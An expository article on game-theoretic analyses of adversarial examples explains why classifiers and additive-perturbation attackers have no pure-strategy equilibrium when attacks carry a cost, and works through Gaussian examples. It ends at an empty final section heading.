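# Nonexistence of pure-strategy equilibria when adversaries apply additive perturbations to classifier inputs

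## The game between a classifier and an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. The most studied alteration is an additive perturbation. The attacker takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of a photograph, and adds a second list τ of the same length, so that the classifier receives x + τ. If the numbers in τ are small enough, a person looking at the photograph won't notice the change. Researchers have published many defences against such attacks, and others have broken many of those defences with new attacks. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides, can be used to study whether this cycle could ever end. It would end if the classifier and the attack were such that neither side could do better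 by changing only its own choice.

Two papers appear to disagree about whether an equilibrium exists, mostly because they analyse games with different rules. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalised for attacking and neither side acts at random. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, proved that a well-known attack and a matching defence form an equilibrium.

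### The players and the payoff

In the game of Pinot and colleagues, every input is a point in d-dimensional space and has a label y, either +1 or −1. Labelled inputs come from a fixed probability distribution that both players know.

The defender chooses a classifier h(x) = sgn g(x), where g is a continuous function that gives each input a score. Inputs with positive scores get the label +1, those with negative scores get −1, and those with score zero form the decision boundary. Continuity is a mild requirement, which linear classifiers and neural networks with the usual activation functions satisfy. It excludes only very irregular rules, such as one that gives +1 to every rational number and −1 to every irrational one.

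The attacker chooses two functions, φ₁ for inputs whose true label is +1 and φ₋₁ for inputs whose true label is −1. The value φ_y(x) is the perturbed version of x, and it has to stay close to the original:

‖φ_y(x) − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the length of the shift, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest distance he may move an input. Pinot and colleagues use Euclidean length, but their results also hold for the maximum norm, under which ε limits the change in each coordinate. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, they give typical budgets of 0.031 in the maximum norm and 0.4 to 0.8 in the Euclidean norm.

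The pair φ = (φ₁, φ₋₁) is an attack map. Since the attacker knows the true label, he can push two identical inputs in opposite directions if they belong to different classes. An attack map cannot treat two identical inputs of the same class differently, because a function has only one value at each point. An attacker without that restriction could carry out a splitting attack by sending half of the probability mass at one input to the left and half to the right.

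Both players care about one number, the classifier's error rate after the attack:

R(h, φ) = P(Y = 1) · P[h(φ₁(X)) ≠ 1 | Y = 1] + P(Y = −1) · P[h(φ₋₁(X)) ≠ −1 | Y = −1]

Here X is a random input and Y is its label. The game is zero-sum because the defender wants to minimize R and the attacker wants to maximize it. It is also infinite because there are infinitely many continuous functions g and attack maps.

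In this formula, a classifier errs when its answer differs from the label the input had *before* the attack. Under this definition, even the best possible classifier usually makes some errors. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) points out that an error rate of zero under attack requires two classes that never overlap and lie at least 2ε apart. Some papers instead compare the classifier's answer with the correct label at the shifted point, so a perfect classifier never errs under their definition.

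For a fixed classifier, the worst-case risk is the highest value of R that the attacker can reach. The attacker handles each input separately, which makes this risk easier to compute. It is the share of inputs for which some point within distance ε receives the wrong label. Pydi and Jog proved, under mild technical conditions, that some attack map attains this value. A splitting attack therefore gains nothing against a fixed classifier, though it can help when the attacker has to move first.

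### Two Gaussian classes on a line

For example, suppose each input is a single number. Inputs of class +1 follow N(1,1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and inputs of class −1 follow N(−1,1). The two classes are equally likely, and the budget is ε = 0.5.

Without an attacker, the optimal choice for the defender is the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input its more probable label under the stated distribution. At a point x, the odds of class +1 against class −1 are e^(2x) to 1. Class +1 is therefore more probable exactly when x is positive, so the Bayes classifier's threshold is 0.

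This classifier misclassifies a class +1 input when the input falls below 0, which is one standard deviation below the class mean. This happens with probability Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for class −1 and therefore overall.

The attacker moves next and can shift each input by at most 0.5. The classifier correctly labels a class +1 input at 0.3, but a shift of 0.4 to the left moves it to −0.1, where the label changes. An input at 0.7 is safe because the largest permitted shift leaves it at 0.2. The inputs between 0 and 0.5 form an attackable strip, since the attacker can move them across the boundary at 0.

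| Position of a class +1 input | Share of class +1 | Result with threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 15.9% | wrong even without an attack |
| between 0 and 0.5 | 15.0% | wrong only if the attacker moves it |
| above 0.5 | 69.1% | right whatever the attacker does |

The worst-case risk is the sum of the upper two shares, Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%. The mirror-image strip from −0.5 to 0 holds 15.0% of class −1. Each strip also contains some inputs of the other class. The strip from 0 to 0.5 contains 9.2% of the class −1 inputs, which the classifier mislabels even without an attack.

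Shifting the threshold does not lower the worst-case risk. At a threshold of 0.2, the attacker can get 38.2% of class +1 and 24.2% of class −1 misclassified, an average of 31.2%. More complicated classifiers do not help either. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) shows that for two equally likely Gaussians of equal variance, the midpoint threshold is optimal under attack as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. This example meets that condition, since ε is 0.5 and half the distance is 1.

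### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that no other strategy beats, given what the opponent plays. Against the threshold at 0, the attacker has many best responses, because he only has to move both strips across the boundary and keep every mislabelled input on the wrong side. The defender's best response to an attack φ is the classifier with the smallest R(h, φ). If the attacked classes still have probability densities, this is the Bayes classifier for the distribution after the attack.

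A pure equilibrium is a classifier h\* and an attack map φ\* that are best responses to each other. For every alternative h and φ,

R(h\*, φ) ≤ R(h\*, φ\*) ≤ R(h, φ\*)

The left condition means that no other attack does more damage to h\*, and the right condition means that no other classifier does better against φ\*. The equilibrium is "pure" because neither player randomizes. In a mixed equilibrium, each player may choose a strategy at random, from a distribution that is a best response to the other player's distribution.

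Games without a pure equilibrium are common, and matching pennies is the simplest. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a point from Ben if the sides match, and otherwise loses a point to him.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: heads** | Anna +1 | Anna −1 |
| **Anna: tails** | Anna −1 | Anna +1 |

In every cell, the loser would do better by turning their coin over, so no cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium. If both players toss their coins, each breaks even on average and neither can do better by changing strategy, so tossing is the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

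*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a classification problem with the same structure. Half of the probability mass is at 0 and belongs to class −1. The other half belongs to class +1 and is split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1, and the defender must choose between two classifiers. The "left" classifier labels numbers below −½ as +1, and the "right" classifier labels numbers above ½ as +1.

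Suppose the defender picks the left classifier. The attacker moves the class −1 mass at 0 to −1, where the classifier labels it +1, and moves the class +1 mass at −1 to 0. The class +1 mass at 1 is already misclassified, so the error rate is 100%. The defender then prefers the right classifier, which labels the moved class −1 mass correctly and errs on at most 50%. The attacker responds by sending the class −1 mass to the right, so the defender switches back, and the cycle repeats. Neither side can improve alone if the defender picks between the classifiers with equal probability and the attacker uses a splitting attack, which sends half of the mass at 0 each way. The error rate is then 75%. This result depends on limiting the defender to these two classifiers. A defender who could also use a classifier that assigns +1 near 0 and −1 further out would make no errors against this attack.

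### Who moves first

Moving second is an advantage in matching pennies, since the player who sees the other coin always wins. In the classifier game the two orders of play correspond to two expressions:

- Defender first: inf_h sup_φ R(h, φ). The defender commits to a classifier, and the attacker then designs the worst attack on it.
- Attacker first: sup_φ inf_h R(h, φ). The attacker commits to an attack map, and the defender then picks the best classifier for the attacked data.

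The symbols inf and sup mean the smallest and largest values, or the limits that the values approach if no strategy reaches them. Defender-first is the usual order in security, where a company releases a model and an attacker then studies it. In the attacker-first order, the attacker must prepare perturbations without knowing which classifier they will meet.

The attacker-first value can never exceed the defender-first value, because whoever moves second has more information:

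sup_φ inf_h R(h, φ) ≤ inf_h sup_φ R(h, φ)

A pure equilibrium turns this inequality into an equality. Let v = R(h\*, φ\*) be the error rate at the equilibrium. A defender who moves first can play h\* and keep the error rate at or below v, so the right-hand side is at most v. An attacker who moves first can play φ\* and guarantee an error rate of at least v, so the left-hand side is at least v. Both sides therefore equal v, and neither player is worse off for moving first. If the two values differ, then, no pure equilibrium exists. The converse also requires that some classifier and some attack map attain the two values, in which case those strategies form an equilibrium.

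In the three-point problem, a defender who moves first without randomizing suffers an error rate of 100%. An attacker who moves first without splitting the mass at 0 can force an error rate of only 50%, because no single destination for that mass fools both classifiers. If both players can randomize, the error rate is 75% regardless of who moves first.

### Why the standard theorems do not settle the matter

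Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and pure strategies. It does not apply to the classifier game, which has infinitely many strategies. Even if it did, it would not show that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, because the equilibrium it guarantees may be mixed, as in matching pennies.

Sion's minimax theorem does allow infinite sets of strategies, and it concludes that the two orders of play have the same value. In return it asks for a well-behaved game. Both strategy sets must be convex, meaning that the average of two strategies is again a strategy, and at least one must be compact, which roughly prevents sequences of strategies from drifting away without a limit. The payoff must also respect averaging. A blend of two attacks may not do worse than the weaker of the two, and a blend of two classifiers may not have a higher error rate than the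 worse of the two. (There is a continuity condition as well.)

The averaging rule fails for both players when the payoff is the error rate. For the attacker, suppose a class −1 input is at 0, the budget is 1, and the classifier labels every number outside the interval from −½ to ½ as +1. The attack succeeds if it moves the input to −1 or to 1, but the average of those two moves leaves the input at 0, where the attack fails. For the defender, suppose there are two equally likely inputs, both of class +1. One score function gives them 1 and −3, and another gives them −3 and 1. Each function misclassifies one of the two inputs, but their average gives both a score of −1 and misclassifies both.

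Randomizing solves this part of the problem, because the expected error of a random choice is the weighted average of the separate errors, but compactness remains an obstacle. Pinot and colleagues note that without further assumptions they could not apply Sion's theorem even to the randomized version of their game. Pydi and Jog had a similar difficulty with a related minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which does not apply when the defender may choose an arbitrary decision region.

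Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game can violate all of them and still have a pure equilibrium. To find out whether it does, we have to work out each player's best responses and check whether any two strategies are best responses to each other.

### Where the game came from

Dalvi and colleagues studied classification as a contest in 2004, before the current interest in image classifiers. Their leading case was spam filtering, where the spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter and the filter's owner adjusts. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, observe that this analysis let each player adapt only once, so it computed best responses but no equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer, with colleagues, then developed prediction games, in which the two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed. They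 found conditions under which there is exactly one pure equilibrium for classifiers of a restricted form, such as logistic regression. Dritsoula and colleagues put no restriction on the form of the classifier but gave the attacker a finite list of possible attacks, and in their model the defender has to randomize. The model in Perdomo and Singer's *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) is closer to the present setting. The attacker adds bounded noise to an input, and the defender draws from a finite set of classifiers. The attacker can choose from infinitely many noise vectors, but n classifiers with k labels divide the input space into at most kⁿ regions on which all their answers stay constant. Only the choice of region matters, so the game is effectively finite and has a mixed equilibrium.

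Both 2020 papers studied games without this finiteness. In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pinot and colleagues let the defender choose any classifier with a continuous score function and penalized the attacker for moving inputs. Pal and Vidal kept the classifier fixed and let the defender perturb the input too. The attacker adds a shift a(x) and the defender simultaneously adds a shift d, each no longer than ε, so the classifier receives x + a(x) + d. The attacker can choose a different shift for each input, while a deterministic defender has to use the same one for all of them.

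## Why no classifier and attack are best responses to each other when attacking has a cost

In the game that Pinot and colleagues analysed, the attacker is penalised for moving inputs, so he moves only those where an attack changes the classifier's answer. The defender can exploit this by changing the classifier's answers in exactly those places, and the attacker then has to change the attack too. Pinot and colleagues proved that this happens whichever classifier the defender starts from. They worked out each player's best response and showed that no classifier and attack can be best responses to each other, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

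### Two ways of charging the attacker

The attacker tries to maximize the error rate minus a penalty:

R_λ(h, φ) = R(h, φ) − λ · Ω(φ)

Here R(h, φ) is the error rate after the attack, and Ω(φ) measures how much the attacker moves. The attack cost λ, a number strictly between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. The result, R_λ, is the penalized risk. Pinot and colleagues consider two penalties:

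- The mass penalty, Ω(φ) = P[φ_Y(X) ≠ X], is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, no matter how far.
- The norm penalty, Ω(φ) = E‖φ_Y(X) − X‖, is the mean distance between an input and its perturbed version. The E denotes the average over all inputs, and unmoved inputs count as zero.

For example, if the attacker shifts 15% of the inputs by 0.4 each, the mass penalty is 0.15 and the norm penalty is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. With λ = 0.5, the attacker's score falls by 0.075 under the mass penalty or 0.03 under the norm penalty.

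The budget ε still applies under both penalties, since each becomes infinite if the attacker moves an input further than ε. The formulas of Pinot and colleagues contain both a penalty and the budget, although Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as replacing the budget.

The mass penalty is meant for situations where the defender watches how often the classifier fails, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should tamper with as few inputs as possible. The norm penalty comes from a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for a short shift that changes the label. That attack doesn't limit the length of the shift, so Carlini and other researchers later proposed discarding any shift longer than a threshold. Pinot and colleagues did this in their experiments by keeping the original image when the attack needed too long a shift.

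The penalty depends only on the attack, so against a given attack, the classifier with the lowest penalized risk also has the lowest error rate. The game therefore remains zero-sum. Unlike an error rate, the penalized risk can be negative, which happens when the penalty exceeds the error rate under the attack.

### The attacker's best response

The attacker can still decide about each input separately, because the penalty, like the error rate, is an average over inputs. Given a classifier h = sgn g, the attacker can leave a class +1 input at x or move it to a point z within distance ε. He gains 1 if h mislabels the input at its final position. If he moves the input, he loses λ under the mass penalty, or λ times the distance moved under the norm penalty.

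His best choice depends on where x lies. In the table, r is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

| Position of the class +1 input | Payoff if he leaves it | Best payoff if he moves it |
|---|---|---|
| already mislabelled | 1 | less than 1 |
| correctly labelled and out of reach | 0 | less than 0 |
| in the attackable strip | 0 | 1 − λ (mass penalty) or 1 − λr (norm penalty) |

The attacker already earns the full point on a mislabelled input, so moving it can only lower his payoff. Moving an input that he cannot get across the boundary also lowers his payoff, since he incurs the attack cost and gains nothing. He therefore benefits only from moving correctly labelled inputs in the attackable strip, where the move causes an error and the gain exceeds the cost.

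The mass penalty is the same however far the attacker moves an input, so he can move each of these inputs to any point within the budget that the classifier does not label +1. Under the norm penalty, he moves them only as far as the boundary. Reaching the boundary is enough because Pinot and colleagues set sgn 0 = 0 in their proofs, so a score of zero matches neither label and an input on the boundary counts as an error whatever its class.

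In symbols, the best response under the norm penalty is

φ₁(x) = π(x) if x is in the attackable strip, and φ₁(x) = x otherwise,

where π(x) is the nearest point that the classifier does not label +1. This is Lemma 1 of Pinot and colleagues. Their Lemma 2 is the same statement for the mass penalty, with π(x) replaced by any such point within the budget. For class −1 the two sides of the boundary swap roles.

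The lemmas also give the highest penalized risk the attacker can reach. Under the mass penalty, it is the error rate without an attack plus (1 − λ) times the share of inputs he can profitably move. Under the norm penalty, each of these inputs adds 1 − λr instead of 1 − λ.

The upper limit on λ ensures that attacking is worthwhile. If λ were 1 or more under the mass penalty, the penalty for a successful attack would be at least as large as the gain, so doing nothing would be a best response to every classifier. In the two-Gaussian example, the threshold at 0 and no attack would then form a pure equilibrium. For the norm penalty, Pinot and colleagues also assume that ε is at most 1, so that even a move of the full length ε incurs a penalty of less than one point. The CIFAR budgets of 0.031 to 0.8 satisfy this assumption. This assumption matters less than the limit on λ, because inputs very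 close to the boundary can always be moved for a small penalty. Without it, the attacker would move only the inputs closer to the boundary than 1/λ, so the strip would be narrower but would not disappear.

The attacker moves the same inputs for any λ between 0 and 1. But even a tiny cost matters because it breaks ties. If moves had no cost, the attacker could move a mislabelled input to any other point where the classifier also mislabels it without changing his payoff. With any positive cost, his only best choice is to leave the input alone, and the proof depends on this.

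### The defender's best response

The defender now chooses a classifier against a fixed attack. For a region B of the input space, let m₊(B) be the probability that an input belongs to class +1 and is in B after the attack, and let m₋(B) be the same probability for class −1. Labeling B as +1 misclassifies the class −1 inputs there and adds m₋(B) to the error rate, while labeling B as −1 adds m₊(B).

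A best response must therefore choose the more probable label on every region. Suppose that after the attack 3% of all inputs are class +1 inputs in B, 5% are class −1 inputs in B, and the classifier labels B as +1. Switching the label to −1 removes five percentage points of error and adds three, so the original classifier was not a best response. Lemma 3 of Pinot and colleagues is the general form of this argument. If h is a best response to φ, then

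m₊(B) ≥ m₋(B) for every region B that h labels +1,

and the reverse holds for every region that h labels −1.

Pinot and colleagues state the lemma for regions rather than in terms of the Bayes classifier because, under the norm penalty, an attack can leave a class without a density. In one dimension, for instance, the attacker moves a strip of inputs onto a single boundary point.

### Why the two best responses never match

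Suppose a classifier h and an attack φ formed a pure equilibrium. Let S be the strip of points that h labels +1 but that the adversary can push across the boundary within its budget.

Because φ is a best response to h, the attacker moves every class +1 input out of S. No other class +1 inputs enter S, since the attacker moves only inputs from the strip and sends all of them out of the +1 region. After the attack, S contains no class +1 inputs, so m₊(S) = 0.

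The attacker leaves class −1 inputs that start in S where they are, because the classifier already mislabels them as +1 and moving them would add a cost with no benefit. Pinot and colleagues assume that both classes occur throughout the input space, so S contains some of these inputs and m₋(S) > 0.

But h labels S as +1, which a best response to φ would do only if m₊(S) were at least m₋(S). Here m₊(S) is zero and m₋(S) is positive, so the defender can strictly lower the error rate by labelling S as −1, and h is not a best response. Since h could have been any classifier with an attackable strip, no pure equilibrium exists. This is Theorem 1 of Pinot and colleagues.

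The class −1 inputs in S can be very rare. Suppose the defender in the two-Gaussian example sets the threshold at 1 instead of 0. The strip on the +1 side then runs from 1 to 1.5. Before the attack, it holds 19.1% of class +1 and only 1.7% of class −1, so +1 is clearly the right label. The attacker then moves the entire 19.1% out, and the remaining 1.7% is enough to make −1 the better label. Under the mass penalty, the defender has even more reason to relabel the strip, because the attacker also moves class −1 inputs into it from the other side.

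The proof requires that the classes overlap and that the classifier has a boundary. If S contained no class −1 inputs, the defender would gain nothing by relabelling S, and a classifier that gives every input the same label has no strip to attack.

The game still has no equilibrium if only the attacker can randomize. Against a deterministic classifier, a random or splitting attack is a best response only if every destination it uses is optimal for the input sent there. Such an attack still moves all class +1 inputs out of S and leaves the class −1 inputs in place, so the defender gains by relabelling. When attacking has a cost and the theorem's assumptions hold, the defender must therefore randomize in any equilibrium the game has.

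### One round of attack and response

The two-Gaussian example shows how large these gains can be. Take the mass penalty with λ = 0.5, and let the defender start with the threshold at 0. The error rate without an attack is 0.159.

In attack A, the attacker moves the class +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 to the left by the full budget of 0.5, and the class −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0 to the right by the same amount. For example, a class +1 input at 0.3 lands at −0.2. The attack moves 15.0% of all inputs and raises the error rate to 0.309. Subtracting the penalty of 0.5 × 0.150 = 0.075 leaves a penalized risk of 0.234, which is still better for the attacker than doing nothing.

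Attack A changes the distribution that the defender faces. The next table shows the share of each class in each region after the attack.

| Region | Class +1 | Class −1 | Label with threshold 0 | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 24.2% | 0% | −1 | +1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 24.2% | +1 | −1 |
| above 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | +1 | +1 |

Each 24.2% consists of 9.2% that were in the region from the start and 15.0% that the attacker moved there. The two middle regions now contain only inputs that the classifier mislabels, so the defender's best response is to swap both labels. The resulting classifier is sgn(x³ − x/4), which changes sign at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Against attack A, it errs only on the class +1 inputs below −0.5 and the class −1 inputs above 0.5, and the error rate falls from 0.309 to 0.067.

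Attack A is now worse for the attacker than no attack. Its penalty is still 0.075, so the penalized risk is −0.008. Without an attack, the new classifier would mislabel class +1 inputs that are between 0 and 0.5 or below −0.5. By symmetry, the same would happen to class −1, and the error rate would be 0.217.

The attacker can do better still with a new attack, B. The relabelled classifier labels class +1 inputs correctly between −0.5 and 0 and above 0.5. Inputs between −0.5 and 0 and between 0.5 and 1 are within reach of the region from 0 to 0.5, where the label is −1. Every class +1 input below 1 is therefore either already mislabelled or open to attack. These inputs make up exactly half of the class, because its mean is 1. The same is true of half of class −1. The attacker must move 28.3% of the inputs to raise the error rate to 0.500, so the penalized risk is 0.500 − 0.5 × 0.283 = 0.358.

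| Classifier | Attack | Error rate | Share moved | Penalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threshold 0 | none | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| threshold 0 | A | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.234 |
| relabelled | A | 0.067 | 0.150 | −0.008 |
| relabelled | none | 0.217 | 0 | 0.217 |
| relabelled | B | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.358 |

Once the attacker has adapted, the defender's best response to attack A therefore has a higher risk than the original threshold, because relabelling replaced one decision boundary with three, each with its own attackable strips.

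The defender can respond again. Suppose that attack B sends all the class +1 inputs it moves into the region from 0 to 0.5, and all the class −1 inputs it moves into the region from −0.5 to 0. The original threshold at 0 labels all of these correctly, so going back to it cuts the error rate from 0.500 to 0.067. Attack A then becomes a best response again, and the players are back where they started. (Going back to the threshold is not even the defender's best option. Attack B removes the class +1 inputs between 0.5 and 1 and leaves the class −1 inputs there, so the defender can also label that stretch −1 and its mirror image +1. This lowers the error rate to 0.023, but the new classifier has still more boundaries to attack.)

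### The same example with a charge for distance

Suppose the defender again starts with the threshold at 0. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves the same inputs as in attack A, but only as far as the threshold. The error rate is again 0.309. The mean distance over all inputs is 0.040, because most inputs do not move and the others move by about 0.27 on average. With λ = 0.5, the penalized risk is 0.289, which is higher than under the mass penalty because the norm penalty is small for short moves.

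After this attack, 15.0% of each class is exactly at 0. The region from −0.5 to 0 contains only class +1 inputs, and the region from 0 to 0.5 contains only class −1 inputs. As before, the defender wants to swap both labels. The two classes are equally common at 0, so either label there adds 0.075 to the error rate. The lowest possible total error rate is 0.142.

No classifier in the game reaches this value. A continuous score that is positive just to the left of 0 and negative just to the right must be zero at 0. Both classes then count as errors at that point, and the error rate is 0.217. If the defender moves the sign change slightly to the right, for instance to 0.001, all the inputs at 0 get the label +1 and the error rate falls to about 0.1419. A sign change at 0.0001 is slightly better, and the defender can always improve a little more by moving it even closer to 0, so this attack has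 no best response.

Pinot and colleagues point out that finding the exact nearest point on a real classifier's boundary can be very hard, especially when the boundary is irregular or the input has many dimensions. An attacker would have to use a point close to the boundary instead, and the paper expects the resulting attack to look much like a best response under the mass penalty. If the attacked inputs spread out around the boundary rather than concentrating on it, the attacked classes can still have densities, and the tie at a single point disappears.

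### Technical details of the proof

The theorem does not require best responses to exist. To rule out a pure equilibrium, it is enough to show that the defender can improve on h whenever φ is a best response to h, even if no classifier is best against φ.

The attacker's best response is easier to establish. The points where the classifier mislabels class +1, including the boundary, form a closed set, so every input in the strip has a nearest point in that set. This depends on the convention that sgn 0 = 0. If boundary points counted as +1, the attacker would have to push class +1 inputs slightly past the boundary. Whatever push he chose, a slightly shorter one would also cross the boundary and incur a smaller norm penalty, so he would have no best response either.

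The attacker's choices for infinitely many inputs must also form a measurable function, meaning one regular enough for probabilities to be defined. Pydi and Jog's worst-case attack map for the game without a penalty is measurable. Applying this map only to the attackable strips and leaving all other inputs unchanged is a best response under the mass penalty.

The nearest boundary point in Lemma 1 need not be unique, as Pinot and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement. Suppose a classifier gives the label +1 only to numbers between −0.4 and 0.4. A class +1 input at 0 is equally far from both ends, so the attacker incurs the same penalty for moving it to either one. The choice doesn't affect the theorem, because the input leaves the +1 region either way and the strip still contains no inputs of its own class.

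The relabelling step in Lemma 3 has a gap. Pinot and colleagues take a region where the classifier gives the less probable label, switch the label there, and conclude that the new classifier has a lower error rate. They do not check that the new classifier is still the sign of a continuous function, as the rules of the game require, and it might not be if the region has a complicated shape. The gap does not affect the two-Gaussian example under the mass penalty, because x³ − x/4 is continuous.

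The theorem can avoid this gap because the defender doesn't have to relabel the whole strip. The defender can choose a small ball inside S and subtract from the score g a continuous bump that is zero outside the ball and high enough at the centre to make the score negative there. The new score is continuous, and the change cannot create new errors because the ball no longer contains any class +1 inputs. Class −1 inputs near the centre, which h mislabelled, now get the correct label, and they have positive probability because both classes occur everywhere. The error rate therefore falls strictly, and the contradiction holds for classifiers with continuous scores.

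## What changes when attacking is free

Theorem 1 of Pinot and colleagues holds for every attack penalty λ between 0 and 1, however small. Its proof relies on the attacker moving an input only when this causes an error, and the attacker has a reason to hold back in this way only if moves are penalized. At λ = 0, the attacker can also make moves that gain nothing against the current classifier. These extra moves can remove the defender's reason to relabel, and in the two-Gaussian example they produce a pure equilibrium.

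### A pure equilibrium in the two-Gaussian example

Suppose the attacker moves every class +1 input 0.5 to the left and every class −1 input 0.5 to the right, whether or not the move changes the classifier's answer. This shifts the two bell curves towards each other without changing their shape, so class +1 now follows N(0.5,1) and class −1 follows N(−0.5,1).

The defender's best response to this attack is the Bayes classifier for the shifted classes. At a point x, the odds of class +1 against class −1 are e^x to 1, compared with e^(2x) to 1 before the attack. The evidence at each point is weaker, but class +1 is still more probable exactly when x is positive, so the best threshold is still 0. Its error rate is Φ(−0.5) = 0.309.

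The attacker cannot do better either, because 0.309 is the worst-case risk of the threshold at 0. The threshold and the full shift are thus best responses to each other and form a pure equilibrium. Both strategies are allowed in the penalty-free version of Pinot and colleagues' game, because the score g(x) = x is continuous and each shift is a function that moves every input by exactly the budget.

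The direction of the shift has to depend on the input's class, not on which side of the boundary the input lies. Pinot and colleagues describe the attacker as moving every point towards the decision boundary, which is slightly misleading if taken literally. A class +1 input at −0.3 is already mislabelled, and moving it 0.5 towards the boundary would take it to 0.2, where the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker who moved every input towards the boundary would reach an error rate of only 0.217.

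Attack A from the previous section, which moves only the inputs in the two attackable strips, also raises the threshold's error rate to 0.309. At λ = 0 it is as good a response as the full shift, but it does not form an equilibrium with the threshold, because the defender can relabel the strips and cut the error rate to 0.067. The table shows what the defender faces after each attack.

| Region | Class +1 after attack A | Class −1 after attack A | Class +1 after the full shift | Class −1 after the full shift |
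|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| −0.5 to 0 | 24.2% | 0% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 24.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| above 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Attack A moves every class +1 input out of the strip from 0 to 0.5, so the defender gains by labelling the strip −1. The full shift moves those inputs out too, but it replaces them with the class +1 inputs that started between 0.5 and 1. It also moves the class −1 inputs that were in the strip further to the right, so +1 remains the better label there. Only 15.0% of the moves in the full shift cause an error. The other 85.0% don't change the classifier's answers, but they keep the defender from exploiting the attack.

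No classifier has a lower worst-case risk than the threshold at 0, because the attacker can use the full shift against every classifier, and even the Bayes classifier for the shifted inputs misclassifies 30.9% of them.

### Why Pinot and colleagues set this equilibrium aside

Pinot and colleagues illustrate this equilibrium with two Gaussian curves, call it pathological and trivial, and introduce the penalty to remove it. They object that the attacker loses nothing by attacking, even when an attack cannot work or the classifier already mislabels the input. In their example of an autonomous car, such an attacker could alter every image the camera might receive on any trip, which they consider highly unrealistic.

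Pydi and Jog reply that their equilibrium result concerns the standard definition of risk under attack, which contains no penalty for attacking. This worst-case risk depends only on which images an attacker could get mislabelled, so altering the others has no effect on it.

Equilibria also often require a player to choose one particular strategy among several that are equally good for him. In matching pennies, if Anna tosses her coin, Ben breaks even whether he tosses his own or always shows heads. The equilibrium still requires him to toss, because if he always showed heads, Anna could choose the side that beats him. If tossing cost Ben one cent, he would rather show heads against Anna's tossed coin, and the mixed equilibrium would disappear. Similarly, most of the full shift's moves gain the attacker nothing against the threshold at 0, but without them the defender could switch to a better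 classifier.

Setting λ = 0 suits a defender who wants a guarantee against every attack within the budget, since such a guarantee shouldn't rely on the attacker saving effort. A positive λ better describes an attacker who fears detection or can only tamper with a limited number of inputs. The word "trivial" seems too dismissive when the goal is a guarantee, because the equilibrium attack proves that no other classifier is safer.

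### What is left of the equilibrium when the cost is small

The equilibrium disappears as soon as λ is positive, but the attacker gains little by abandoning it when λ is small. Pydi and Jog define a δ-approximate pure equilibrium as a classifier and an attack from which neither player can gain more than δ by switching strategy alone. With δ = 0, this is an ordinary pure equilibrium.

Suppose the mass penalty applies to the earlier example, where the threshold is at 0 and the attacker uses the full shift. The full shift moves every input, so its penalized risk is 0.309 − λ. The attacker's best response moves only the 15.0% of inputs where a move causes an error, so its penalized risk is 0.309 − 0.150λ. The attacker can therefore gain 0.850λ by switching. The defender has no reason to switch, because the threshold at 0 is still the best response to the full shift.

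| Attack cost λ | Penalized risk of the full shift | Penalized risk of the best response | Attacker's gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.0085 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.294 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | −0.191 | 0.234 | 0.425 |

At λ = 0.01, the attacker gains less than one percentage point by dropping the useless moves. At λ = 0.5, the value used for the worked round in the previous section, the full shift is worse than not attacking, which would give the attacker 0.159. The full shift is worse than not attacking for every λ above 0.150.

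The attacker gains less under the norm penalty. The full shift has a mean distance of 0.5 and the best response has a mean distance of 0.040, so the attacker gains 0.460λ by switching to the best response.

The same reasoning applies beyond this example. Suppose that h\* and φ\* form a pure equilibrium when attacks carry no penalty, and then add a penalty. No attack can raise the error rate of h\* above the level that φ\* already reaches, so the attacker can gain only by reducing his penalty. He can reduce it by at most the penalty for φ\*, which is no more than λ under the mass penalty and λε under the norm penalty. Any pure equilibrium of the game without a penalty is therefore a λ-approximate equilibrium of the game with the mass penalty.

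This also limits how much the order of play can matter. In the two-Gaussian example with the mass penalty, an attacker who moves first can guarantee a penalized risk of at least 0.309 − λ by using the full shift. A defender who moves first can keep it to at most 0.309 − 0.150λ by setting the threshold at 0, so the values under the two orders of play differ by at most 0.85λ. Theorem 1 rules out an exact equilibrium at λ = 0.01 as well as at λ = 0.5, but at 0.01 the advantage of moving second is less than one percentage point.

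### Pydi and Jog's theorem

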